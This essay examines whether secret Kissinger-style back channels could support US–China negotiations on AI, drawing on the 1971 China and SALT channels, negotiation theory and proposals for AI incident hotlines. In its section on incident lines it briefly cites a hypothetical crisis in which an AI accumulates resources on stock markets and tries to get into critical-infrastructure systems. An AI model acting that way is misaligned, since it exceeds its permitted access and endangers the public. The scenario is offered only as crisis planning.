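# Can secret back channels work for US–China AI diplomacy?

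## What a secret back channel is and how Kissinger's worked

Back-channel diplomacy is negotiation that the leaders of two states authorise and keep secret, often while their diplomats negotiate openly. The best-known examples date from 1971, when Henry Kissinger, national security adviser to US President Richard Nixon, arranged Nixon's visit to China and broke a deadlock in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. Both times he used channels that Secretary of State William Rogers learned of only at the last moment. The United States and China now lead the world in artificial intelligence and face dangers from it, such as accidents and misuse, that neither can contain alone. Whether secret talks could help them depends partly on what made Kissinger's channels work.

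### From hidden to public

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John 2006) defines back-channel talks as official negotiations that the parties conduct in secret, alongside an acknowledged "front channel" or in place of it. They are official because the negotiators have a mandate. Back-channel negotiators can explore terms and make tentative commitments, and they are usually closer to the leader than regular diplomats are. Kissinger was a leader's envoy, someone the other side knows speaks for the head of state or party, whatever their formal post. In the strict sense, a secret back channel is a set of talks between people authorised by two leaders, who hide the talks from the public and from most of both governments.

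Secret talks give a government deniability, meaning it can disown a proposal or contact that fails or becomes known. Secrecy also delays audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. A president who has sworn never to deal with an enemy can find out in private whether a deal is worth that damage.

Most other kinds of contact are less hidden, and several of them carry much less authority.

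| Kind of contact | Who talks | Who knows about it | Can it commit the governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret back channel | Persons authorised by the two leaders | The leaders and a few aides | Yes, if the leaders agree |
| Quiet official talks | Officials in their ordinary roles | Both governments, but not the public at the time | Yes |
| Track Two | Unofficial experts | Usually no secret, though the discussion is private | No |
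| Track 1.5 | Experts, with officials who attend in a personal capacity | Usually no secret, though the discussion is private | No |
| Hotline | Offices that each government designates | The public knows of the line, but not what passes over it | It carries messages and is not a place for bargaining |
| Announced Track One talks | Diplomats, ministers or heads of state | Everyone | Yes |

The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* notes that many people call Track 1.5 and Track Two dialogues, the middle rows of this table, "back channel" diplomacy. These meetings take place behind closed doors, but the label confuses privacy with the authority to negotiate for a government. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the example of a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that American research institutes ran with China from 2004 to 2019.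 Officials valued its frankness, but nobody there could negotiate weapons cuts on a government's behalf.

A Track Two meeting can become a secret back channel if its members receive a mandate. The talks in Norway that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began among unofficial participants and ended as negotiations between the parties. Wanis-St. John describes a similar change in South Africa. The justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in 1985 and told President P. W. Botha only later. The conversations became official secret talks when Botha authorised them.

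Hotlines differ from secret back channels in that the two governments usually announce them, since a crisis line is of little use if nobody trusts it or knows about it. In 1971, an improved US–Soviet hotline was itself an item on the arms negotiators' agenda.

### The approach to Beijing

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had no diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China and recognised the rival government on Taiwan instead. Within two weeks he sent Kissinger a memorandum telling him to privately encourage the idea that Washington was exploring a rapprochement. *Getting to Beijing* (Dube, 2011) includes the memorandum in its chronology of declassified papers. Since the White House had no direct line to Beijing, Nixon asked the leaders of Romania and Pakistan that summer to pass on the message. Kissinger wrote on a staff memo about the Pakistani effort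 that this was strictly a White House matter and that he wanted no discussion of it outside the building.

The US and China did have an ordinary diplomatic channel in Warsaw, where the US ambassador met Chinese diplomats in January and February 1970. At the second meeting, the Chinese offered to receive an American envoy in Beijing. The State Department wanted to go slowly, and Nixon overruled it. Kissinger told the Pakistanis that formal channels were hard to keep discreet because too many people saw what was happening, and he offered Beijing a direct line to the White House. Then American troops invaded Cambodia, and the Chinese broke off contact for months.

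Nixon ordered a new attempt in September 1970. Kissinger tried several routes at once, including Romania and Jean Sainteny, a French friend who knew people at the Chinese embassy in Paris. Documents that Burr (2002) edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the Pakistani route was the one that worked. In October Nixon told Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, that he was willing to send a secret envoy. On 9 December the Pakistani ambassador, Agha Hilaly, brought Kissinger a reply from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, who said an envoy would be welcome to discuss the removal of US forces from Taiwan. Zhou added that Mao Zedong and Mao's deputy, Lin Biao, supported the message. A week later Kissinger replied that Washington wanted a wider agenda.

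Zhou took more than four months to answer that message. In January 1971 the Romanian ambassador brought Kissinger a note in which Zhou called Taiwan the key issue and said that Nixon would be welcome in Beijing to discuss it, but nothing came through Pakistan. Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when, on 27 April, Hilaly delivered a reply in which Zhou offered to receive Kissinger, Rogers or Nixon himself publicly in Beijing. At the end of May Zhou wrote that an open visit by Kissinger might be better, but that China would keep it secret if the Americans preferred. Nixon answered on 4 June that strict secrecy was essential.

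So the demand for secrecy came from Washington. This fits poorly with Nixon's statement to the White House staff on 19 July that there would have been no invitation without secrecy. His own reasons for secrecy were probably largely domestic. In April he had reminded Kissinger that American opinion was still against Communist China, and Taiwan had powerful supporters in Congress.

Very few Americans knew about the back channel. The Departments of State, Defense and Commerce and the CIA took part in formal reviews of China policy until July 1971 without knowing that Nixon was seeking direct contact with China's leaders, according to a summary of the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972*. Rogers learned of the trip on 8 July, a few hours before Kissinger's plane left Pakistan for China. As a cover story, Nixon told him that Yahya had asked for an emissary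 to collect an important message and that the Chinese had then unexpectedly asked Kissinger to come on to Beijing. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, described the meeting in a diary entry on the Nixon Library's *July 8, 1971* page, and was evidently relieved at how well Rogers took it. At the US embassy in Pakistan, almost no one but the ambassador, Joseph Farland, knew where Kissinger was going.

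Kissinger claimed to have a stomach complaint. A decoy motorcade drove to a mountain resort with a Secret Service agent slumped in a car, while Kissinger flew to Beijing before dawn on 9 July in Yahya's own aircraft, with three aides and two other agents. The secret nearly got out. Winston Lord, one of the aides, recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that a news agency reporter apparently saw them leave, but the reporter's editor thought he was crazy and killed the story.

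Kissinger spent 49 hours in China, about 17 of them in talks with Zhou. He made major concessions on Taiwan. He said that the United States did not advocate "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and promised to withdraw two-thirds of the US forces on the island once the Vietnam War ended. He also told Zhou he expected the two countries to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in a second Nixon term. In return, China invited Nixon and promised to receive no other American politician before him. Kissinger wrote in his 1979 memoir that he and Zhou had mentioned Taiwan only briefly in the first session, but Burr counts about nine pages on it in the 46-page record.

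The two sides spent much of the remaining time on who had asked for the visit, since each wanted the other to appear to have sought it. At one point the Americans waited for hours while Zhou, Lord guesses, consulted Mao. In the final text, Zhou extended an invitation "knowing of President Nixon's expressed desire" to visit, which let both governments save face.

Nixon read the announcement on television on 15 July, six days after Kissinger had landed in Beijing. Only a few governments were to get advance notice, minutes before the broadcast. The surprise damaged relations with Japan, which had an understanding with Washington that the two would coordinate on China, as the National Security Archive records. The White House agreed to tell reporters that only Nixon, Kissinger and Rogers had known, leaving out even Haldeman, according to his diary entry published by the Nixon Library (1971).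 The content of the talks stayed secret much longer than the visit, and the US government released the transcripts of the talks with Zhou only in 2001. It also kept secret for decades the intelligence on Soviet forces that Kissinger gave the Chinese, which Burr (2003) describes in *Nixon's Trip to China*.

### The Dobrynin channel and the arms talks

Kissinger's Soviet channel started earlier and ran for longer. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that Nixon proposed it in February 1969 at his first meeting with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, accepted. Kissinger and Dobrynin met alone, usually in the White House, without telling the State Department. For almost two years they mainly exchanged views and managed crises. Detailed bargaining began in January 1971. The Soviet and Chinese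 channels were parts of one strategy. William Hyland, an aide who was with Kissinger in California that month, remembered him planning to break deadlocks over Berlin and nuclear arms through Dobrynin while signalling to China that Washington was ready for a significant move (memoirs quoted in the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*).

The arms deadlock concerned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in Helsinki in November 1969 under Gerard Smith for the Americans and Vladimir Semenov for the Soviets. The Soviet Union, which was adding long-range missiles quickly, wanted a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, meant to shoot down incoming warheads, before any limits on the missiles themselves. Nixon wanted both together, because the American ABM programme was his best bargaining tool for slowing the Soviet build-up. His own officials disagreed,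 and their quarrel leaked to the newspapers. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret recordings to show that he and Kissinger, frustrated by the leaks, kept the whole matter from the officials responsible for it.

On 9 January 1971, at the Soviet embassy, Kissinger said the United States would accept an ABM agreement if Moscow undertook to keep negotiating limits on offensive weapons and both sides started no new intercontinental missile sites until they had agreed on those limits. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would settle this framework in an exchange of letters, and Smith's and Semenov's teams would work out the rest.

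Dobrynin confirmed the Politburo's agreement in principle in early February. Kissinger expected to finish quickly, but the Soviet leaders were busy with a party congress and Dobrynin was away in Moscow for much of the next two months. Kissinger could not tell Nixon until late April that Moscow had accepted the basic terms.

In May the secret talks caused confusion in the official ones. Over dinner and then during five hours on a boat, Semenov described to Smith a package very like the one Kissinger had put to Dobrynin. Smith had never heard of it and reported it as a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May in some distress. Washington would now have to send Semenov a formal answer, and Kissinger could not explain where the idea came from, "because no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin kept replying that Semenov had no authority and that Smith must have misunderstood.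 The transcript, in the State Department's *155. Editorial Note*, does not show whether Moscow was testing the Americans or Semenov simply talked too much. Two days later Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on the wording of a joint statement.

Smith, Rogers and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, learned of the deal on 19 May. Nixon and Kissinger had worried that one of the three might resign or go to the press. None did, although Rogers was visibly upset. The next day Nixon announced that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Kissinger's January offer had stayed secret for just over four months.

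The channel stayed secret longer than the deal. Kissinger could not mention Dobrynin to reporters, and Nixon was annoyed that some of them credited Smith and Semenov with the breakthrough. In February 1972, Kissinger was still telling Dobrynin what Rogers did and did not know, so that the ambassador would not let anything slip when he met Rogers. Dobrynin called this a "unique situation" in a cable to Moscow, which Burr (2007) published in English in *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador*.

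The framework was loose, and the Soviet delegation was soon arguing again that the ABM treaty should come first. Still, the framework led to an ABM treaty and a five-year freeze on additional offensive missiles, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev concluded in Moscow in May 1972. Kissinger, working without the experts, had mishandled the question of submarine missiles during the negotiations.

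Kissinger estimates that the regular negotiators did at least 90 percent of the work on SALT, and that he and Dobrynin stepped in only when those negotiators were stuck. He had a motive to say so, because critics accused him of acting on his own. But the joint statement of May 1971 mostly supports him, because it settled the order of business and left the numbers, dates and sites to the delegations.

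### What the two channels had in common

Five conditions held in both successful cases, and most of them are easy to see in the documents. Two cases are not enough to prove that these conditions caused the success.

The first is that the governments owned what they were bargaining over. Kissinger could offer to withdraw troops from Taiwan, and Dobrynin could offer to stop building missiles. Nixon feared that Congress would undermine his bargaining position by cutting the money for his ABM programme, but he didn't need any company's consent. Missile silos and ABM sites were also large and fixed in place, which made it easier for each side to verify that the other was keeping an agreement.

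Very few people in Washington knew about the channel, but the Soviet circle was wider. Dobrynin reported to the Politburo and could draw on Foreign Ministry experts who knew of the talks, and he told Kissinger in May 1971 that his whole government was working on each sentence. In December 1970 the head of the Soviet SALT delegation leaked the secret discussions of a summit to his American counterpart. Keeping the circle small was mainly an American requirement, and it had a bureaucratic purpose. Kissinger writes that the channel worked best while the departments did not know of it, because once they understood that he would break deadlocks himself, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions.

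Each envoy plainly spoke for his leader. Nixon had told Dobrynin in person that he wanted this direct link, and Kissinger saw the president almost every working day. After hearing Kissinger's report on the Beijing talks, Haldeman noted that Zhou had clearly been consulting Mao directly during them (Nixon Library, *July 13, 1971*). A fourth condition was that both sides wanted the result. Haldeman wrote in the same entry that the Chinese seemed to want the visit as badly as the Americans did, which made them easier to negotiate with. They had good reason to want it, since in August 1969 a Soviet diplomat had asked an American official what Washington would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Soviet leaders wanted a settlement over Berlin and feared that Washington and Beijing would combine against them. Secrecy did not create any of these interests, and when one side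 was distracted, as Moscow was during its party congress, the channel went quiet.

Finally, the critical secrets didn't need to last long. Kissinger's visit had to stay hidden for six days, the SALT bargain for four months, and the serious exchange with Zhou for about seven months. The Dobrynin channel lasted for years, but it was breaking down by the start of Nixon's second term, and the departments had learned how it worked by then.

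Artificial intelligence most obviously strains the condition of government ownership, because private companies build nearly all the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run and alter them, and no government can recall such an open-weight model once people have copied it. Washington does have one large source of leverage in its chip export controls, which restrict the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models.

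As of December 2026, the contacts on AI that Washington and Beijing acknowledge are near the public end of the scale, unlike Kissinger's secret back channel. They have an official dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. In September, in a year of summits between their leaders, they also agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a hotline for alerts about serious AI incidents.

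## The case for a secret channel

Washington and Beijing already discuss AI openly, but their September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The case for secrecy is that in secret talks the two governments could make offers that neither will make in an acknowledged meeting.

### Why an offer is easier to make in private

In *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, Pruitt (2008) retells a small example from a NASA procurement officer. Talks with a contractor had reached a deadlock. The contractor's negotiator suggested a cup of coffee, but the two men went to the government negotiator's office, where the government negotiator asked what it would take to reach agreement. They settled on a figure between their two positions, which the contractor's negotiator thought he could persuade his company to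 accept.

In the meeting room, each man had a team beside him. Almost any concession hurts someone on a team, who can then block it. By custom, negotiators in formal talks also don't take back a concession once they have made it. In private, both sides usually understand that a suggestion is non-binding, and they drop it if nobody is interested.

The political scientist David Stasavage gave a more general account in a 2004 article on open-door and closed-door bargaining. In it, representatives bargain for constituents who can't be sure that the representatives share their interests. If the constituents watch every move, a representative's surest way to prove loyalty is to hold out, even when a compromise would serve the constituents better and holding out may wreck the talks. Behind closed doors, the constituents see only the result, so a representative gains much less from posturing. But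 secrecy also makes it harder for them to detect a representative who has betrayed them.

Stasavage built on a model from Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, which concerns negotiators' skill instead of their loyalty. The negotiators in the model differ in how well they can read the opponent, and their employers don't know who is good at it. When employers can watch the whole negotiation, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to appear more skilled.

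In both models, the negotiator faces an audience that can reward or punish them but is unsure of their views or abilities. This fits a delegation of career officials well, since their superiors will read the record of the meeting. It fits an envoy like Kissinger less well, because Nixon knew his views and abilities. But Nixon had to worry about voters and Congress, so secrecy still protected him even if Kissinger didn't need it.

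Private talks also reveal what each side wants. Governments inflate their public demands, partly as a bargaining tactic, and may not have ranked their own priorities. In the secret talks before South Africa's transition from apartheid, the government insisted that any future system must keep capitalism and private property. The African National Congress was divided, but its representatives tried to assure the government that they did not oppose this. According to Wanis-St. John, leaders can also make different proposals in the secret and the open talks and compare the reactions. He thinks they use back channels to manage four uncertainties: the other side's real priorities, the political damage from entering talks at all, the actions of "spoilers" who want to wreck a deal, and the risk that a leader becomes associated with a failure.

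Some trades may be possible only in private. Malis and Smith (2021) model a leader who makes a concession to a foreign power in return for a diplomatic visit, which domestic rivals may read as a sign of foreign support. If the rivals can watch the bargaining, the leader does better without such a trade. If they see the visit but can't be sure what the leader conceded for it, the trade can happen. The foreign power always gains from the trade, but the leader may not, which is a reason for some caution about the argument for secrecy.

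Threats can work in a similar way. In the model in Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), a private threat can be just as effective as a fully credible public one. Public threats are usually considered more credible because a leader who makes one will face audience costs for backing down. But Kurizaki also considers the domestic audience of the government that receives the threat. Its leader would be humiliated at home by giving in to a public threat, but may be able to give in to a private one unnoticed. The private threat is therefore less credible but easier to obey. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

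*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) provides a little experimental evidence that private threats can be credible. US citizens in a survey judged how willing a state in an imagined crisis was to fight. Both public and private threats made the state seem more willing, and public threats were only slightly more effective. But ordinary citizens are a poor stand-in for a foreign ministry, and the experiment tested threats, while the case for an AI channel is mostly about offers.

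### Evidence from peace talks

The best real-world evidence comes from civil wars and territorial conflicts. In 1993 Israelis and Palestinians were negotiating publicly in Washington and secretly in Norway. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian official who worked on the secret talks, recalled that the delegations in Washington seemed to spend "almost 100 percent of their time blaming one another", while those in Norway spent at least 90 percent of their waking hours negotiating. Egeland had reason to flatter his own project, but the Norway talks did produce an agreement within months, while the Washington talks produced none.

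Secret talks also continued through events that stopped the public ones. When Israel deported 415 activists of the Islamist movement Hamas in December 1992, the Palestinian delegation left the Washington talks until April. The secret meetings in Norway began in January and went on without a break. Over the next two years Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) reached six major agreements, and Wanis-St. John finds that five of them came from a mixture of secret and open talks. For the largest, the Interim Agreement of 1995, a small secret group settled the main concepts by July, and delegations of about a hundred people on each side then worked on the details. Kissinger described much the same division of work in the nuclear arms talks.

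These cases probably make back channels look more successful than they are. Scholars can study only the secret talks that someone later chose to reveal, and participants are more likely to publicise a success. Wanis-St. John did find one unpublished draft, a framework for a permanent peace that Israeli and Palestinian negotiators finished in secret in October 1995. Days later an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, and neither side thought it feasible to publish the text. Because the talks were secret, neither leadership had to defend the draft in public, but the work was also lost.

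Scholars who make the case for secrecy also acknowledge its drawbacks. Wanis-St. John argues that back channels produce early breakthroughs and then diminishing returns. Leaders who agree in secret must either carry out a deal that the excluded groups never accepted or break their word to the other side. Opposition grows, which pushes the leaders back into secret talks. In later work, Wanis-St. John again treats bargaining within one's own side as a central problem that back channels exist to manage, though they can make it worse over time.

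Pruitt and Mikhail Troitskiy, a scholar of negotiation, both favor using secrecy early and then giving it up. Pruitt compares the ten months of the Oslo talks with Northern Ireland, where nine years of back-channel contacts came before the formal negotiations. Secret intermediaries there used the time to bring in more parties, including most of the armed groups, and those parties then reached the final agreement in acknowledged talks. Troitskiy said at a Tufts University event that early secrecy can widen the range of terms both sides would accept, but that if it lasts too long, the people who must ratify the deal feel ambushed.

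### Why AI might suit a secret channel

American politicians have good reason to avoid being seen bargaining with China over AI. Allison (2024), a Harvard scholar of US–China rivalry, reports in *The National Insecurity of AI* that the American national security community is "virtually unanimous" that the United States must stay ahead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that one country would win outright. Semafor reported that month that the debate over such talks did not split neatly along party lines, so a president who opens a negotiation can't count on his own party to defend it.

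The problem also affects people well below the president. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, warns that outsiders may think participants are improperly dealing with an adversary, which can hurt their careers. It also warns that officials may see the meetings as unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy. It recommends keeping confidential who said what, and perhaps who attended.

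Chinese officials, for their part, see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden. He was interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper story of May 2026, and also recalled that in private both Xi Jinping and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to understand that AI called for some form of cooperation. Yet the Chinese delegation at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended.

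The contrast between the leaders' private tone and the delegation's public line is roughly what Stasavage's theory would predict. But Sullivan's own explanation is simpler. He thinks the Chinese leaders accepted the idea in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. If he is right, secrecy would not help, because it only helps a government that wants a deal but can't risk looking as if it does.

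Interest does seem to have grown since then. Pruitt holds that enemies start to talk when they find the conflict hopeless, costly or risky and have some hope of an acceptable agreement, and that secret talks need less of this "readiness" than open ones. Sullivan says that China now has a greater stake in the matter and feels more urgency about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI, describes a similar shift in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Sullivan and Shanahan both support such talks, which may incline them to see progress. Still, a secret channel has the most to add when readiness is moderate and uneven.

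Some analysts doubt that the two countries' shared interests are strong enough to support a secret channel. In *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?*, Shi reports the view that unofficial dialogue has become much less effective because the countries no longer have a common rival, as they did in 1971. Supporters of an AI channel therefore have to argue that a shared danger can replace a common rival. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, heard a sense of "shared vulnerability" about AI in unofficial meetings in China. But a common rival is a more reliable reason to talk, because it threatens both countries whether or not they agree about AI.

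Kurizaki's argument also applies to AI. In September 2026, NPR reported that the Trump administration had publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models through "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and had threatened sanctions. Beijing responded by accusing Washington of using a "Cold War playbook". After that, any Chinese move against distillation would look like giving in to Washington. A private warning might have let Beijing restrain its companies and call it domestic regulation.

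### A worked example: chips for testing

The most obvious trade between the two countries would link US chip controls, which Beijing complains about, to the spread of dangerous AI, which worries Washington. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply in The Strategist to Kissinger and Allison's proposal for AI arms control, argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop that spread while enforcing chip controls aimed at China. One way to address this problem is to make the controls part of the bargain.

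Suppose the United States offered export licences for a fixed number of AI chips, some way behind the best ones. In return, China would have its leading companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen, and its testers would exchange methods and results with American ones. An American president who proposed this publicly would be accused of selling the country's lead to its main rival. A Chinese leader who did so would be admitting that American chip controls hurt China, and opening Chinese models to scrutiny by the government that imposed them.

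Before offering anything, an envoy could ask what Beijing would be willing to test, and whom it would tell, if licences were available. The answers might show that the two sides want less than they demand in public. Beijing might care more about an assurance that Washington won't revoke the licences than about the number of chips. Washington might accept tests for only hacking and biological weapons.

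Such a package also crosses departmental lines. In Washington, the Commerce Department handles the licences, while companies hold much of the knowledge about dangerous capabilities. In Beijing, the officials who want chips may not be the ones who would supervise the tests. In ordinary talks each department guards its own subject, so a meeting about safety can turn into a complaint about exports. Two envoys who answer directly to their leaders can bargain over that complaint as part of the package.

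Privacy could decide whether anyone makes the offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president thinks the offer has a 30 percent chance of success, that success is worth 10 points to him, and that a public rejection loses him 10 points. A public offer is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so he won't make it. A private rejection hurts him only if it leaks. If the chance of a leak is one in five, a private offer is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = +1.6.

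More generally, if *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit, *C* the loss from an exposed failure and *q* the chance of a leak, a private offer is worth making when *q* is below *pB* / ((1 − *p*)*C*). In this example the threshold is about 43 percent. But voters may punish a president more for a hidden failure than for an open one. If the loss from exposure is 20 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 21 percent, and a one-in-five risk of a leak is barely acceptable. The calculation also leaves out any criticism of a deal that succeeds.

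If Beijing refused, American critics would have no public offer to attack. If it accepted, the governments could announce a licensing decision and a technical exchange as separate measures, without saying they were linked. Washington would still need a way to check that the test results were honest. Carnegie Endowment (2026), arguing for US–China talks on AI, advises the US government to work closely with frontier developers because they know their products best. An envoy who excluded the companies would be bargaining over tests without the people who design them.

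Only part of the package needs secrecy. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, suggested that the two governments use their official dialogue that September to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. That could lead to an exchange of testing methods. Chips are the difficult part, because Washington can hardly offer them in public as its side of a deal.

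### Who argues for it

Few people have publicly proposed a Kissinger-style channel for AI, and Kissinger himself did not go that far. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison 2023), published the month before Kissinger died, proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each leader would explain his own view of AI's risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track Two diplomacy, would prepare the next round. Formal negotiations would eventually follow, and perhaps an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

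Kissinger and Allison wanted the candour of private talks but didn't ask for the secrecy of the 1971 visit. The meeting would have been public knowledge, and only the conversation private.

The essay's reasons for talking come from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow wanted to destroy each other's power and still found what the essay calls "islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb from other countries and preventing unauthorised launches. They agreed in informal discussions not to interfere with each other's surveillance. A year later Allison repeated the argument in reply to those who called talks with China a fool's errand. He gave the example of the electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the president's authority. Once the United States had them, it was better off if the Soviet Union had them too. Testing for dangerous AI abilities could be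 similar, since each country is safer if the other's companies notice a problem early.

Kissinger and Allison also write that AI is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. That could be a reason to use envoys who can skip the bureaucracy, but they save time only when both leaders are paying attention. Kissinger sometimes waited months for an answer through his own channels.

Other former officials value AI safety talks mainly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They were speaking of the acknowledged dialogue, so their view is at most indirect support for a secret one. Beijing can also learn the same things about Washington.

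Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, described the clearest recent case of officials trying out an idea in private. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told NPR that her side used Track Two meetings to suggest possible levels and topics for renewed talks. Officials then negotiated these ideas through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

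Shanahan credits years of similar unofficial discussion for the leaders' 2024 pledge to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Sacks says people in such meetings speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. These accounts support the claim that governments can test a proposal with little risk before they publicly commit to it. They don't support the bolder claim that an envoy could negotiate a trade over something as contentious as chips. Beran's government was asking to restore contacts that both countries had kept up before, and it did the bargaining in formal channels. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in unofficial talks on economics, says such talks can buy time and prepare the ground but need support from both governments to work.

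## The case for regular official talks, and the case for no bargain at all

Most people who write about US–China talks on AI want something other than a secret back channel. Some want official meetings that both governments announce and repeat until they become routine. Others doubt that any bargain with Beijing over AI is worth making, in private or in public. Few in either camp discuss Kissinger's method directly, so most of their case against it has to be inferred from what their own proposals would require.

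### Meetings that stop being news

Richard Haass, who once ran policy planning at the State Department, told a conference in Hong Kong in June 2026 that meetings between senior American and Chinese officials should be routine instead of "news". He wanted the relationship "institutionalised and regularised" (Nurmamat, 2026, *US-China talks need to be ‘institutionalised’ to ease tensions in AI era*). He also called for deeper cooperation on technologies such as AI, and thought greater transparency was essential to avoid a downturn in relations.

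Regular talks would also weaken the case for secrecy. Leaders hide talks partly because the press treats each meeting as a concession or a breakthrough, which it does partly because meetings are rare. If officials met every few months, each meeting would signal little and there would be less to hide. Nixon did not have this option because the United States had no embassy in Beijing. But regular talks would reduce only the political risk of meeting. A president afraid to offer chips in public would still be afraid to offer them at a routine official meeting.

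The two governments have not yet held regular official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that they had gone more than two years without official AI talks after May 2024, while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours practical cooperation alongside competition. On a podcast from Brookings, a Washington think tank, two Americans who spent seven years in Track Two talks on AI and national security also stressed the importance of sustained dialogue.

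Rare public summits can become ceremonial. After the September summit, Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". Regular working-group meetings would help because they involve little ceremony. Secrecy would also help, as when Kissinger and Zhou talked for about 17 hours without an audience.

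### An alert line needs people who answer

The best reason for regular official talks is to prepare for emergencies. Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on emerging security threats, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that borrows from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which the two armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from the record that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

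The maritime talks are an imperfect model, since China broke them off, along with other military contacts, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. A regular meeting is more awkward to cancel than an occasional one, but a government that is angry enough will still cancel it.

A 2024 article in Lawfare described two ways an AI crisis might begin. In the first, one of thousands of autonomous American military systems malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants China to know that the machine's behavior is unintended. In the second, China learns that an AI from a company in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to act.

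Whoever answers a call about an AI incident has to understand the report, believe it and reach someone who can act on it. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the existing lines are poorly suited to this. They lack specialists who could describe an AI incident or judge how serious it is, and the telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. They would need named duty officers, an agreed vocabulary and practice calls, which involve too many people to keep secret, and a leader's envoy known to only a handful of aides couldn't do the duty officers' job.

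The obvious objection to a crisis hotline is that Beijing may not answer. Logogram notes that American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence link during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline dozens of times. An essay in War on the Rocks acknowledges that Beijing rarely uses crisis links but argues that Washington is right to pursue them.

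The same essay describes how, in the autumn of 1950, China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously. Zhou Enlai had sent one of them through the Indian ambassador, but nobody in Washington with the power to halt the advance believed the messenger. Two decades later, Zhou and Kissinger successfully used the same kind of private route through a third country.

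The silences of 1999 and 2001 were probably political decisions, which rehearsal can't prevent. That leaves some room for a secret envoy as a fallback who might reach Xi when the official lines go unanswered. The AI incident channel that the governments agreed to in September would still need its own staff.

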